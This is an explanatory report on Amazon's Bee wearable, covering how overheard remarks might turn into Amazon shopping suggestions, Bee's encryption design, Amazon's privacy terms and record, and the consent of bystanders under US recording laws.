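Amazon's dish soap example comes from its description of the Frontier, not from the passage on the shopping connection. Amazon says that Bee remembers the soap and, separately, that items people mention can become recommendations. It doesn't directly say that mentioning the soap could lead to a recommendation, but that is a safe inference.

Suppose Maya tells Tom, "We're out of dish soap, I'll buy some on the way home." The table shows the steps from her remark to a possible purchase.

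| Step | What happens | Documented or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Remark | Maya mentions the soap while the microphones are on | Documented, in Amazon's example |
| Transcript | Bee turns her speech into text and deletes the audio | Documented |
| Extracted need | Bee picks out "buy dish soap" | Documented for to-dos, inferred for shopping |
| Match to a product | Software chooses one or more soaps from Amazon's shop | Inferred, since Amazon does not explain the method |
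| Display | The soap appears on the homepage or in a Bee app | Documented, but not how soon or for how long |
| Decision | Maya buys the soap or ignores it | Inferred from Amazon's use of the word "recommendations" |

Bee already extracts to-dos, so the simplest design would pass "buy dish soap" from the to-do list to the shopping connection. Amazon could also have built a separate system that looks for products anywhere in a transcript. That system might suggest a product after Maya mentions that she used to like a certain brand, while one based on to-dos would probably ignore the remark.

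Matching the remark to a product is the least documented step. Maya didn't name a brand or size, so the software has to use other information to choose. If she has bought the same soap from Amazon three times, that is the obvious one to show. If she has never bought soap there, the software might suggest a popular one. It is also unclear whether Bee passes Amazon only the words "dish soap", the whole sentence or something else.

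The suggestion could easily come too late. Maya plans to buy the soap on her way home, so she may already have bought it at the supermarket when she opens Amazon's homepage that evening. Amazon would not normally know about that purchase. Bee might pick up her saying that she has bought the soap, but neither company appears to have explained whether this would cancel the suggestion. One late suggestion does no harm, but someone who sees many of them will probably stop looking.

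The last step belongs to Maya, since no source describes Bee buying anything by itself.

### When nobody names a product

*Amazon's new Bee AI device* (Schwartz, 2026), a TechRadar article criticizing the feature, gives one example of a person who casually mentions that their back hurts. Schwartz acknowledges that Amazon has not said Bee will turn every overheard complaint into a recommendation, but thinks the shopping connection creates an obvious way to do so.

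If Maya complains about her back, the first two steps are the same as for the soap. From the third step on, the outcome is uncertain because she has named a problem, not a product. Bee could leave the remark in the summary, store it as a fact about her, suggest that she see a doctor, or infer that she needs to buy something.

Before Amazon owned Bee, the company's software suggested Lactaid after Victoria Song joked about her stomach. The software had no shopping connection then, so the incident doesn't establish how the current feature works. But it suggests that the technology can recommend a product in response to a complaint, and that Amazon would have to decide whether to allow this.

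Maya's remark about her back would also be harder to match to a product than her remark about dish soap. She might benefit from a heating pad, a different chair, a new mattress or none of these, depending on a cause she may not know. A wrong guess would also be more awkward than with dish soap, because many people would not want a colleague to see a row of products for a medical problem on their screen. Amazon does not appear to have published a list of subjects that the shopping connection ignores.

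### When a friend names the product

Suppose Tom tells Maya, the Bee user, that his headphones have broken and he needs a new pair. He has named a product and stated a need, so his remark is as clear as the one about soap, but the need is his rather than Maya's.

Amazon's phrase "items you mention" would exclude Tom's headphones if "you" means only the user. Bishop described the feature more loosely, as covering products that "people" mention in everyday conversations. Amazon may have chosen "you" only because it was addressing customers, so its wording doesn't establish whether the feature covers products other people mention.

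Bee can retain what friends say about products, such as the title of a book they recommend. Siegler found that it eventually identified his relatives' "wants and needs". He did not test the shopping connection, so his experience shows only that Bee can collect the information needed for product suggestions.

A suggestion based on Tom's remark could be useful if his birthday is coming up. It could also be the result of a mistake, if Bee confused the speakers and recorded that Maya needs headphones. Maya might not be able to tell from the homepage alone whether Bee had made that mistake.

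The table applies a literal reading of each description to several cases. "Possible" means that the wording allows a suggestion, not that anyone has documented one.

| What happens | "Items you mention" | "Insights from your life" |
|---|---|---|
| Maya says she will buy dish soap | Yes | Yes |
| Maya says her back hurts | No, she names no item | Possible |
| Tom says he needs headphones | No, if "you" means the user | Possible |
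| Tom recommends a book and Maya repeats the title | Yes | Yes |
| Maya books a campsite by email | No, she says nothing aloud | Possible |

### How a remark combines with purchases and browsing

Amazon could combine the remark with other information about the customer. Amazon says it personalises its shop using information including purchases, searches, saved items, product reviews and conversations with Alexa for Shopping. Someone who regularly buys non-dairy milk, for example, may see other non-dairy products.

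Some suggestions work by association. PYMNTS's *Amazon Adds Personalized Recommendations to Shopping App* gives the example of a customer who buys a comforter and then sees matching sheets and pillows. The customer never asked for sheets, but people who buy a comforter often want them.

Recommendation systems commonly gather a manageable set of candidates from a huge catalogue, then rank them by how likely the customer is to want each one. A spoken remark could help at both stages. Maya's mention of dish soap would add soaps to the set, even if she had never looked at one on Amazon. Her past purchases could then move unscented or refillable soaps up the list. Amazon has not explained how Bee's suggestions fit into its system, so this is only a likely outline.

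Amazon already uses what customers say to Alexa in a similar way, even when they have not asked to buy anything. If someone chatting through an Echo Show mentions that their sourdough starter needs feeding every 12 hours, Alexa for Shopping can suggest flour and fermentation tools. Amazon could plausibly do the same with a remark that Bee records.

A stated intention can be more informative than a click because people click for many reasons, including curiosity and accident. As an invented example, suppose one customer in 200 will buy dish soap this week, and those customers are five times as likely as everyone else to click on a bottle of it. A click then raises the chance of a purchase from 0.5% to about 2.5%. If those customers are a hundred times as likely as everyone else to say they will buy soap, saying so raises the chance from 0.5% to about 33%.

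The advantage shrinks if Bee makes mistakes, such as attributing a television advert's mention of soap to Maya. People with no plan to buy soap would then produce the same signal as people who need it, making the signal less reliable. Jokes and abandoned plans cause a similar problem even when the transcript is perfect.

Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) argues for the value of stated intentions. It gives the example of a customer who tells Alexa that they need the best lamp for their child's room. That sentence reveals what the customer wants, who it is for and where it will go. Amazon Ads contrasts this with passive scrolling. The reasoning is sound, although Amazon Ads was selling advertising space and so had a clear incentive to stress the value of such conversations.

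However, Amazon also says that details from shopping history are among the most useful for personalisation, because they come directly from customers' choices. The two claims are compatible, since a remark is good evidence of what Maya needs now, but her past orders are better evidence of which version she will pay for.

There is some evidence that people act on recommendations based on what they have told Amazon. Amazon reports that nearly 20% of customers who created Interests, which are descriptions of things they want Amazon to watch for, added a recommended item to their cart. But these customers had made the effort to describe what they wanted, and they may not have bought the items they added. Amazon also reports that customers exploring items on Alexa devices make three times more purchases with Alexa+ than with the older Alexa, but that could just be because Alexa+ is a better assistant.

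Neither figure covers Bee, and Amazon does not appear to have published any test of Bee's suggestions. Such a test would need to measure the extra sales that the suggestions cause. If Maya was already going to buy soap from Amazon, the suggestion may have saved her a search without earning Amazon anything more.

### Controlling or removing suggestions

The clearest control users have is choosing not to connect Bee to Amazon.com. Since the connection is optional, users should also be able to disconnect it later, but neither company appears to have published instructions for doing so.

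Amazon's shop has general controls that might help with individual suggestions. On the About You page, customers can see and edit the details Amazon uses for personalisation, or remove those they don't want it to use. To find the page on a computer, they hover over their name at the top right of Amazon's site, click the name and choose About You. They can also ask Alexa for Shopping, "What do you know about me?"

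Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2026) describes another page, Improve Your Recommendations, where customers can switch off "Use this item for recommendations" for individual products. They can also edit their browsing history. These tools suit someone who bought a toy for a nephew and keeps seeing toys. It is less clear how they would work for soap that Maya mentioned but never viewed or bought, because Amazon does not document whether items from Bee appear on either page.

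Maya can delete a transcript or a stored fact in Bee. This may prevent later suggestions, but it might not remove one already on Amazon's homepage. If the two services keep separate records, she would have to correct both.

There is no documented way to exclude a topic, such as health or gifts, from shopping suggestions. According to TeckNexus, the topic and location limits that Bee was planning in 2025 would have paused listening automatically. Even if Bee has since released them, they would not let someone get a summary of a doctor's appointment without product suggestions from it. For now, the reliable way to prevent the suggestions is to turn off the microphones, which also prevents the summary.

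Bee's output might still influence shopping suggestions when the shopping connection is off, because Amazon also draws on what customers share with Alexa. Suppose Maya connects only Alexa+, asks for her Bee to-dos and hears "buy dish soap". No source appears to explain whether Amazon treats this exchange as something she has shared with Alexa. To be certain that Bee's output stays separate from shopping, she would have to leave both connections off.

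It is also unclear what happens to earlier signals after someone disconnects Bee or their subscription or free trial ends. Amazon could delete them, stop using them or let them keep influencing recommendations. A new owner who connects Bee to Amazon.com for the 30-day trial and then decides not to pay could still have a month of remarks in their shopping profile.

The privacy link on Bee's site leads to Amazon's general notice, dated 30 June 2026, more than three months before the shopping connection. According to the notice, Amazon usually keeps a copy of the earlier version when customers update their information. Removing a detail from recommendations may therefore not delete it. Customers can ask Amazon to delete personal information, but their right to deletion depends on the law where they live.

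Owners can test some of this themselves. Maya could mention an unusual product she has never searched for, such as an accordion strap, and see whether Amazon suggests it. If it does, she could disconnect Bee and check whether the suggestions continue. She could conclude less if no suggestion appeared, because Amazon often tests several versions of its homepage features and may not show every customer the same thing.

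### Whether companies can pay for a suggestion

Neither Amazon nor Bee appears to have said whether Bee's suggestions can include paid placements. If Maya has bought the same brand of dish soap for years, an unpaid recommendation would probably show that brand first, but a paid one could show a competitor's instead.

Amazon already sells advertising in conversations with its assistants. Amazon Ads describes sponsored products in Alexa for Shopping and audio or visual ads on Alexa devices. If someone asks Alexa+ to show them mirrorless cameras, for example, a sponsored camera can appear in the results. The customer can then ask about it or tell Alexa to add it to the cart.

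Advertisers' existing sponsored campaigns are automatically eligible for Alexa for Shopping, and Amazon automatically enrols them in ads on Alexa+. If Amazon extended advertising to Bee's suggestions, it could presumably use the same campaigns and have a large supply of ads from the first day.

But Amazon Ads published its guide in June 2026, four months before the shopping connection, and the guide does not mention Bee. A customer who asks Alexa for a camera expects to see products, but Maya was talking to Tom, so an advert based on their conversation would be more likely to put her off. She also pays for Bee Pro and may reasonably expect its suggestions to serve her rather than an advertiser. Amazon therefore has reasons to keep Bee free of ads, even though they could earn it money.

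Maya might see advertising even if nobody can pay for the suggestion itself. Amazon places sponsored prompts on product pages, and clicking one starts a conversation with Alexa for Shopping. Clicking an unpaid soap recommendation could therefore take her to a page that promotes another brand. According to Amazon Ads, nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt continue the conversation about the brand, and adding prompts to one type of ad increases conversions by 6%.

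Amazon could also use Maya's remark to choose ads elsewhere in its shop, even if it keeps paid placements out of the suggestions. Its general privacy notice allows it to use personal information for interest-based advertising. Whether that permission covers information from Bee depends on what Amazon receives through the connection and what it has promised about that data.

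## What Amazon can see and do with the data

On its home page, Bee promises that conversations are private by default and that not even Amazon can access the data unless the user shares it. This promise matters because the device records so much. In the conference talk *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence*, Steve Korshakov (2026), a founding engineer at Bee, estimated that one person captures about ten million tokens a year. Tokens are the word fragments that AI models read, so this is roughly 20,000 words a day. He thought a week of wearing a Bee was enough to learn "virtually everything" about someone.

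Amazon's access depends on the kind of data. The table assumes that Bee's system works as the company describes it.

| Data | Does Bee or Amazon keep it? | Who can read it? | How can the user delete it? | What is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | No | Nobody, after Bee processes it | Deletion is automatic | How long processing takes, and where it happens |
| Transcripts | Yes | The user and Bee's protected software | In the app, or with the whole account | Whether Bee keeps them for people on the free plan |
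| Summaries, to-dos, facts and other inferences | Yes | The user and Bee's protected software | In the app, or with the whole account | Whether facts disappear along with the transcript they came from |
| Signals sent to Amazon.com or Alexa+ | Probably | Amazon | In Alexa's privacy settings for Alexa requests, no documented way for Amazon.com | What they contain and how long Amazon keeps them |

### Audio, and whether Bee can make recordings

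Amazon wrote in October that audio from any Bee device "is never stored" and that nobody can access or share it.

Software has to hold sound at least briefly to turn it into text, and neither company says how long. An older copy of the guide to Bee's command-line tool for exporting data includes a sample transcript labeled "realtime: false". This suggests that Bee transcribes some audio after recording it, in which case it would need to keep the audio until then. But a label in a sample file is weak evidence, and the delay could be a few seconds.

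It is also unclear where speech is converted to text. Bee planned in 2025 to process data on the device, but neither Amazon nor Bee has advertised the Frontier or the Eclipse as able to do so. Speech therefore presumably still reaches Bee's servers, either as audio or as text produced by the phone.

Siegler most likely meant word-for-word transcripts when he said Bee can also make recordings, so his remark probably doesn't contradict this. Amazon and Bee both use "recording" loosely for a session with the microphones on. Amazon rules out stored audio in the same sentence that mentions prompting users to get permission from the other people on a call "each time a recording is started". In a talk about protecting privacy, Korshakov described the device as a microphone that "records everything".

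The export tool also supports this. It produces text files of conversations, summaries, facts and to-dos, and its guide lists no audio. Siegler had also just bought his Bee, so he was probably in the free trial of Bee Pro, which includes transcripts. No source describes a way to play back a conversation. Such a feature would contradict Amazon's promise, and thousands of owners would be able to see it.

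### Transcripts and what Bee infers from them

Bee keeps the text of conversations. Its comparison of the two plans lists transcripts, daily summaries, templates and insights into patterns as Pro features. Free users get conversation summaries, which Bee can only write after making a transcript. Bee may then discard the transcript or keep it without showing it to the user.

The stored data includes more than what people said. An exported conversation can include the time, the coordinates of the place and a label for each speaker. A daily summary can also cover the user's email and calendar. Bee's co-founder wrote for Amazon in early 2026 that the software can detect patterns over months, such as how a customer tends to respond when stressed, or promises they make on Mondays and drop by Fridays.

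Inferences like these can be more sensitive than the transcripts. Suppose Maya tells Tom that she slept badly, tells her sister a week later that she has lost her appetite, and cancels two dinners by email. Software with access to both conversations and her emails could infer, correctly or not, that she is depressed, even if she hasn't told anyone that she is.

Amazon says customers can delete their personal data, including transcripts and summaries, at any time. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* adds that users can delete their whole account in the app's settings menu. Developers can delete a single fact or to-do with the commands in Bee's *API* documentation. Bee stores each fact as a separate entry, so deleting a transcript might leave behind the facts that came from it, and someone who wants to remove all trace of a conversation may need to check both. Neither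 Amazon nor Bee appears to have published how long deleted data remains in backups.

### Three ways to encrypt a conversation

Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the key can read it. This is straightforward for a message between two friends but harder for Bee, because a language model has to read Maya's conversation to summarise it. Whether Amazon can read it too depends on who holds the key and where the model runs.

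The most common approach is encryption in storage. The company scrambles the files on its disks but usually holds the key, so its servers can unlock the text whenever a feature needs it. This protects customers if someone steals a disk, but the company can still read the files, so customers have to rely on its internal rules.

With end-to-end encryption, only the user's own devices have the key. The password manager company 1Password calls this its strongest defence but acknowledges that it limits features that need server processing. Because a server couldn't decrypt the text to summarise it, Maya's phone would have to run the model itself, which would drain its battery and probably mean using a smaller, less capable model.

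Confidential computing is a way around this problem. AMD's *Your AI Provider Doesn’t Need to See Your Data* (2025) explains that the processor sets aside a sealed area of encrypted memory where a model can work on the data without exposing it to the company that runs the machine. The text is readable inside the sealed area, but an employee who inspects the memory from outside sees only scrambled data.

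The user needs assurance that the sealed area is running the right software, because a malicious program inside it could copy everything out. The usual solution is attestation, in which the machine provides cryptographic proof of exactly which software it has loaded.

| Approach | Could Amazon read a stored transcript? | Could Amazon read it while a model writes the summary? | What does the user have to trust? |
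|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage, with Amazon holding the key | Yes | Yes | Amazon's rules and access controls |
| End-to-end encryption, with the model on the phone | No | No, the work never leaves the phone | The app |
| Confidential computing, with the user holding the key | No | Only the software in the sealed area can | The processor, the software and the checks on both |

### The system Bee uses

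Bee uses confidential computing, with the user's phone holding the key, according to Korshakov's talk. Users cannot turn the encryption off. If Maya has lunch with Tom, the system should work like this:

1. Maya's phone, which holds the only permanent copy of her key, connects to Bee's servers.
2. The phone checks which software the servers are running, and whether that software appears in a public log. Bee uses Sigstore, an existing service for such logs.
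3. If the checks succeed, the phone shares the key with the main server, which copies it to similar machines in the protected area.
4. Bee's own AI models write the summary inside Bee's protected perimeter, so the readable text does not go to an outside AI company. The machines running the models never receive the key.
5. The servers have to forget the key after seven days. Bee considered 24 hours too short, because some people don't open their phone for a day and Bee would stop working for them.

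The phrase "Encryption that only you control" on Bee's home page is therefore a simplification. Maya has the only lasting copy of the key, but Amazon's machines hold temporary copies. Bee's *Your AI, your memory* also calls one of its developer tools "end-to-end encrypted". Strictly, that term excludes services whose servers decrypt the text, but usage varies. 1Password, for example, describes its confidential computing as an extension of end-to-end encryption into the cloud.

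The machines belong to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS states that its operators have no mechanism for accessing the current generation of its rented servers. This reassures outside companies, which mainly worry about AWS staff. It helps Bee's users less, because the team renting the servers now works for Amazon too, and a team can normally see what is on its own servers. Korshakov called this the big change after the acquisition, and said Bee had needed to add protection against threats from inside the company.

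One such threat is an engineer quietly replacing the software with a version that leaks transcripts. To prevent this, a separate part of Amazon controls the public log, and Bee's engineers cannot add to it. Very senior employees have to approve changes. Korshakov thought this made an unauthorised change "virtually impossible" at a company of Amazon's size.

If Bee built the system as he described, it protects privacy much better than most consumer gadgets do. But the evidence is mainly his word, and he helped build it. He said that Bee works with high-profile security auditors, but it does not publish the audit material. He also promised to publish the details of the attestation method, but Bee does not appear to have done so. AI Engineer's *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent* (2026), a write-up of the talk, adds that knowing which software is running doesn't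 prove that it is free of bugs.

The design also protects Maya better from a curious employee than from Amazon's management. An employee acting alone would have to get past another team and the checks on Maya's phone, but management could approve a less private version through the normal process. The public log would record the new version, but outsiders might learn only that the software had changed, not what the change did. Most encrypted services have a similar weakness because the same company writes the app and its updates.

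Korshakov gave the talk about eight months after the acquisition and several months before Bee launched its desktop app and its connections to Alexa+ and Amazon.com. It is unclear how the desktop app accesses the key, or whether someone who loses their phone can recover their conversations.

### What turning on a connection changes

Amazon's promise excludes data that users choose to share, and connecting Bee to another service is the obvious way to share it.

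Amazon has to know which dish soap to show on Maya's Amazon homepage, so even the most private design of the shopping connection must send Amazon some information. If Maya says she needs a large suitcase because she is leaving her husband in March, Bee's protected software could pass on only the word "suitcase". It could also pass on the sentence or the summary of the whole conversation, from which Amazon would learn far more. Neither company has documented which of these Amazon receives.

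Bee could, in theory, make suggestions inside its app more private by fetching a range of popular products and choosing between them on its protected servers, without revealing to Amazon's shop which one matched the conversation. But there is no sign that Bee does this, and the same connection also covers the homepage.

When Bee is connected to Alexa+, Alexa can only read out a meeting summary if it receives the text. Under the *Alexa Terms of Use*, dated 14 May 2026, Amazon keeps people's voice and text inputs in its cloud, along with their shopping lists and information from outside services they have linked, such as email. It uses this data to provide, personalise and improve its services. Bee may not count as an outside service because Amazon owns it. The terms are also unclear about whether Amazon keeps Alexa's answers. Amazon advises people not to share sensitive information with Alexa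 if they don't want it used for these purposes.

Bee deletes the audio of Maya's lunch with Tom, but if she asks an Echo speaker that evening what she promised him, Alexa records her question and sends it to the cloud. She can review and delete recordings, their transcripts and typed requests in the Alexa app under More > Alexa Privacy, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

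Amazon has published a page explaining how it handles data from the Oura ring, but it does not appear to have published an equivalent for Bee. When someone links the ring to Alexa+, Amazon stores their sleep, activity and heart-rate data in its cloud, handles it under its general privacy notice and uses it for personalisation. If Amazon treats Bee the same way, Maya's summaries would move from storage that Amazon cannot read to storage that it can.

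Owners can also weaken the protection without using Amazon's shop or Alexa. The export tool saves conversations as ordinary text files, which anyone with access to the computer may be able to open. Owners can also connect assistants such as Claude. These usually run on their makers' servers, so whatever they read would normally leave the computer and fall under the other company's terms. Bee advertises that data "stays on your machine" when people connect an assistant, which is true of the connection software but usually not of the assistant itself.

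### What Amazon's Privacy Notice allows

Amazon does not mention Bee in the general Privacy Notice to which Bee's site now links, nor the promise that only the user holds the key. There appear to be no current legal terms specific to Bee's conversations. Under the notice, Amazon may use personal information to:

- recommend products and personalise its services;
- choose interest-based ads, though without using information that personally identifies the customer;
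- develop and deploy generative AI models;
- have other companies do work for it, such as analysing data, provided they use the information for nothing else;
- comply with the law, which can include releasing information to others.

These permissions are much broader than Bee's promises but do not contradict them, because the notice covers what Amazon may do with information and the encryption limits which information it can read. If Maya turns on no connections, Amazon may in principle have permission to train a model on her transcripts, but it cannot read them to do so.

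Once a user connects Bee to Amazon.com, Bee's encryption no longer protects the data Amazon.com receives. Amazon's privacy notice seems to be the main limit on how the company can use that data, and it permits both advertising and AI development. Amazon does not appear to have said that it uses Bee data for either purpose, or to have ruled it out.

If police legally demanded Maya's transcripts and the system worked as described, Amazon could give them only scrambled text. But it could still give them readable records of what she had asked Alexa and which products it had matched to her conversations.

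Users would be better off if Amazon put the encryption promise in the notice. The promise on Bee's home page still has some force, because US regulators can act against companies that mislead customers in their advertising. But Amazon could edit that page more easily than it could withdraw a commitment in its legal terms.

Amazon also writes in the notice that it is "not in the business of selling" customers' personal information. Mozilla Foundation's *Amazon Echo Pop*, a critical review of one of Amazon's speakers, argues that Amazon instead sells access to that information by letting other companies use it to target ads. These descriptions can both be accurate, because a headphone maker can pay Amazon to show ads to likely buyers without learning that Maya is one of them. Amazon's statement offers some reassurance to people who worry about strangers obtaining their conversations, but none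 to people who object to seeing ads based on those conversations.

### Bee's earlier terms

Bee used to have its own privacy notice, last updated on 2 September 2025. BGR reviewed it in early 2026 and found that Bee could collect voice patterns, health and fitness data and location, and could share data with affiliates and service providers, including "AI or machine learning services". Bee had not sold personal information in the previous twelve months, but it had shared limited data with outside advertisers.

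Bee probably shared data about who had responded to its ads, not what people said in recorded conversations. Its stated purpose was to give users more useful and relevant ads and to measure how well those ads worked. Amazon's general notice describes its own data sharing in almost the same words. Amazon gives advertising companies an identifier, such as a code made from an email address, so that they can, for example, stop advertising an app to someone who has already downloaded it. BGR's account does not specify which data Bee shared, so the conclusion that Bee did the same is an inference from the similar wording.

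Amazon does not appear to have directly answered BGR's point about advertisers. The closest thing to a reply is the co-founder's post from early 2026, in which she wrote that Bee had added a layer of privacy since joining Amazon so that neither company could read transcripts and summaries. This implies that Bee's earlier system did not guarantee this privacy.

The old terms may still protect people who bought a Pioneer in 2025. According to Amazon's notice, when it buys a business, customer information remains subject to the promises in any earlier privacy notice unless the customer agrees otherwise.

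### Amazon's record with voice and video

Critics of Bee often point to how Amazon has handled recordings from Alexa and Ring. In 2019, news reports revealed that human reviewers listened to some Alexa recordings. Amazon said this helped improve the service, and after a backlash it let customers opt out.

In 2023, Amazon settled two cases with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In one, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, and Amazon paid $25 million. The other concerned Ring, Amazon's home camera company, which had allowed employees and contractors to access customers' videos. Amazon paid $5.8 million for refunds and had to improve users' privacy. It disputed the FTC's claims in both cases and denied breaking the law. When Amazon bought Bee, TeckNexus noted that Ring had also given police footage without a warrant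 or the user's consent.

Amazon defends its privacy practices by pointing out that Ring now offers end-to-end encryption on eligible devices, so only a phone the user has enrolled can unlock the videos. Ring customers have to turn this on, whereas Bee encrypts everyone's conversations. SiliconANGLE reported that when reporters asked about privacy at the time of the Bee purchase, an Amazon spokesperson called the company a "strong steward" of customers' data.

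The Alexa and Ring cases involved recordings that Amazon's staff could open. Bee's system should make similar abuse much harder, since it deletes the audio and encrypts the text with a key that staff do not have. The cases are more relevant to data that leaves Bee through a connection, because Amazon's rules and its employees' conduct would again affect how that data is used.

A closer parallel is a change to Echo speakers in March 2025, when Amazon removed an option that let some owners stop their Echo from sending voice recordings to its servers. Amazon said that Alexa's new generative AI features needed the processing power of its cloud, and that customers could still choose not to have their recordings saved. Few people had used the option, but those who bought an Echo partly because of it lost that protection.

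Amazon could face a similar choice with Bee, because a future feature might be easier to build, or work better, if Amazon could read the transcripts. In its privacy notice, Amazon promises to get the affected customers' consent before making its practices materially less protective of information it has already collected. This would cover the lunches Maya has already recorded, but Amazon could still introduce weaker terms for later ones.

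## The consent of other people in the conversation

Maya chose to buy a Bee, subscribe to Bee Pro and connect it to Amazon.com. Tom made none of these choices, but Bee transcribes what they both say at lunch, and his remark about needing headphones might affect what Amazon suggests to her. Tom is a bystander, someone whose speech a Bee device processes but who is not its user.

### The objection from a former Amazon engineer

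The day after the launch, Jeff Williams objected that Bee's consent prompt and indicator light reach the wearer but not the people being recorded, Bishop reported. Williams is a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business who now runs information security at Sigma360.

The prompt fits his description, because Tom learns about the recording only if Maya tells him. Amazon refers only to permission from "call participants", so it is unclear whether the prompt also appears before in-person conversations, where people will mostly use a wearable.

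Tom can at least see the light if he looks at Maya's wrist, but he could mistake it for a fitness tracker's, and he won't know what it means unless he already knows what a Bee is. BGR made a similar complaint about the Pioneer, whose light was not immediately visible when the device was worn on the wrist.

Amazon replied by pointing to its safeguards, including the reminders to ask permission and the automatic shut-off. The reminders address part of the objection. If Maya asks, Tom gets a real choice, and a question from a friend is much clearer than a light. However, this depends entirely on Maya asking, and neither Amazon nor Bee has described any way to check that she did.

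The automatic shut-off addresses a different problem, which is that people forget to turn the device off. It only works when there is silence, so it cannot protect Tom while he is talking, and most of Williams's objection still applies.

The objection would apply to an ordinary voice recorder too, and a complete technical solution is hard to design. Bee has no speaker to announce its presence. The startup's 2025 plan to record only people who had consented would have directly addressed Williams's objection, but neither company appears to have announced that it works.

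A written notice for bystanders would be easier. Apple's *Myna Third-Party Participant Notice* (2026) is addressed to people in meetings where Apple employees use Myna, a note-taking tool. If someone objects, the employee must turn the tool off, or let the person leave and catch up on the meeting another way. An employer can enforce such a rule more easily than Amazon could between friends, but Amazon could still publish a page explaining to people like Tom what Bee does with their words.

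### What US law requires

Federal law is the most permissive. *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a case about Alexa, quotes the rule from section 2511 of title 18 of the US Code. Someone may intercept a conversation if they are a party to it, or if one of the parties "has given prior consent", unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong that someone can sue over). Maya is a party to her lunch with Tom, so her own consent is normally enough under federal law.

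California and Washington are stricter, requiring all-party consent.

| | Federal law | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree? | One party, who can be the person recording | Everyone | Everyone |
| Which face-to-face conversations? | Those people reasonably expect nobody to intercept | Confidential ones | Private ones |
| What can a person claim? | $10,000, or $100 a day if that is more | $5,000 per violation | Actual damages, or $100 a day up to $1,000, plus legal costs |

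The federal and Californian amounts come from O’Connell, in *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, a column for financial advisers.

Section 631 of California's Penal Code covers wiretapping, mainly of calls and other messages sent over a line. Section 632 forbids intentionally recording or eavesdropping on a "confidential communication" without consent (Wilson Sonsini, *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider*, 2025). A conversation over lunch in California would normally come under section 632.

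In Washington, Amazon's home state, the State Legislature's *Privacy, Violating Right of* (2023) makes it unlawful to intercept or record a private conversation with an electronic device "without first obtaining the consent of all the persons engaged in the conversation". One person's consent is enough in some cases, including emergencies and threats. A violation is a gross misdemeanor.

Washington law treats everyone in a conversation as having consented to recording if one person announces to the others, in any reasonably effective way, that the conversation is about to be recorded. The announcement must also be on the recording, but Bee deletes the audio. A transcript that includes the announcement may be enough, but this has not been settled. Maya's safest course is to turn Bee on and make the announcement her first sentence.

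Washington also bars courts from using information obtained by breaking this law, with narrow exceptions. If a dispute like Siegler's over the hotel drink went to court there, and the exchange counted as private, a customer who hadn't told the bartender about the device might be unable to use Bee's summary as evidence.

Even the federal rule doesn't allow a recording when nobody in the conversation has consented, which can happen if the owner leaves the device behind. If Maya leaves her phone on the table with an Eclipse attached while she goes to the counter, and Tom starts talking to another friend, Maya is no longer a party to the conversation and neither Tom nor the friend has agreed to be recorded.

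Something similar has happened with meeting software. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes the case of Lindsay Waninger, a scientist dismissed during a remote meeting in February 2025. The AI note-taker Fireflies kept transcribing after she left and gave her the transcript, in which a former colleague hoped that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for discrimination in August 2026. The transcript may have exposed a wrong, but her colleagues presumably did not expect her to read it.

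### Why deleting the audio may not settle the matter

Amazon stresses that Bee never stores audio. This reduces the harm a leak could do, but recording laws mainly concern the moment of capture. Washington's law covers intercepting a conversation as well as recording it, and applies to devices designed to "record or transmit" one. If a microphone picks up Tom's voice and sends it elsewhere for transcription, deleting the audio later doesn't undo that. Bee also keeps a transcript, which may contain every word he said.

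The Alexa case, Garner v. Amazon, is the best guide to how a court might treat Amazon's own products. One of the plaintiffs, Lorlie Tesoriero, lived with an Alexa device that her husband had set up. She complained about "false wakes", in which the device wrongly detects its name and records a household conversation.

In March 2026, Judge Robert Lasnik made several rulings on her claim that bear on Bee:

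- Amazon's terms claimed to cover everyone who used Alexa under the husband's account, but they did not bind her.
- The existence of Amazon's policies "somewhere on the internet" did not show that she knew about the recordings or agreed to them.
- When she deliberately spoke to Alexa, she implied her consent, because the device has to record a command to carry it out.
- Once she had sued, she plainly knew about false wakes. By continuing to live with the device, she consented to later recordings.

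Tom is talking to Maya, not Bee, so he is closer to someone Alexa records after waking by mistake than to someone giving Alexa a command. Maya's acceptance of Amazon's terms probably doesn't count as his consent. But if he knows that her Bee is on and keeps talking, a court may well find that he agreed, so it matters whether bystanders understand what the light means.

In a footnote, Lasnik wrote that the issue was whether Tesoriero had consented to the recording, not how Amazon later stored or processed it. The footnote weakens the argument that deleting the audio makes consent unnecessary, but it is not conclusive, because it was about Alexa commands, and Amazon kept Alexa's recordings.

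If Maya tells Tom that she is recording and he agrees, she has probably complied with Washington law even if she never mentions Amazon.com. Tom may think he has agreed only to meeting notes, without realising that his words could also help Amazon choose products to show her. Recording law doesn't necessarily give him a say in that use.

Tesoriero can still pursue her Washington claim, but only over false wakes from before the lawsuit. Her federal claim and those of two other people can also proceed. In May 2026, Amazon was opposing an attempt to revive a consumer protection claim on behalf of a wider group, according to Law360's case-tracking page, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2021).

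### Lawsuits over AI note-takers

In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, which makes an AI note-taker for online meetings. He had no Otter account, but another participant's software had recorded him on a call. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Otter typically asks the meeting's host for permission to record but does not by default ask everyone else. Brewer's case is now part of In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation, which combines four lawsuits.

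On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims against Otter.ai to proceed under federal and Californian wiretapping law and an Illinois law on biometric data. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Lee decided only that the accusations were plausible enough to continue, not that Otter had broken the law, though some commentary on the ruling suggests she found that it had.

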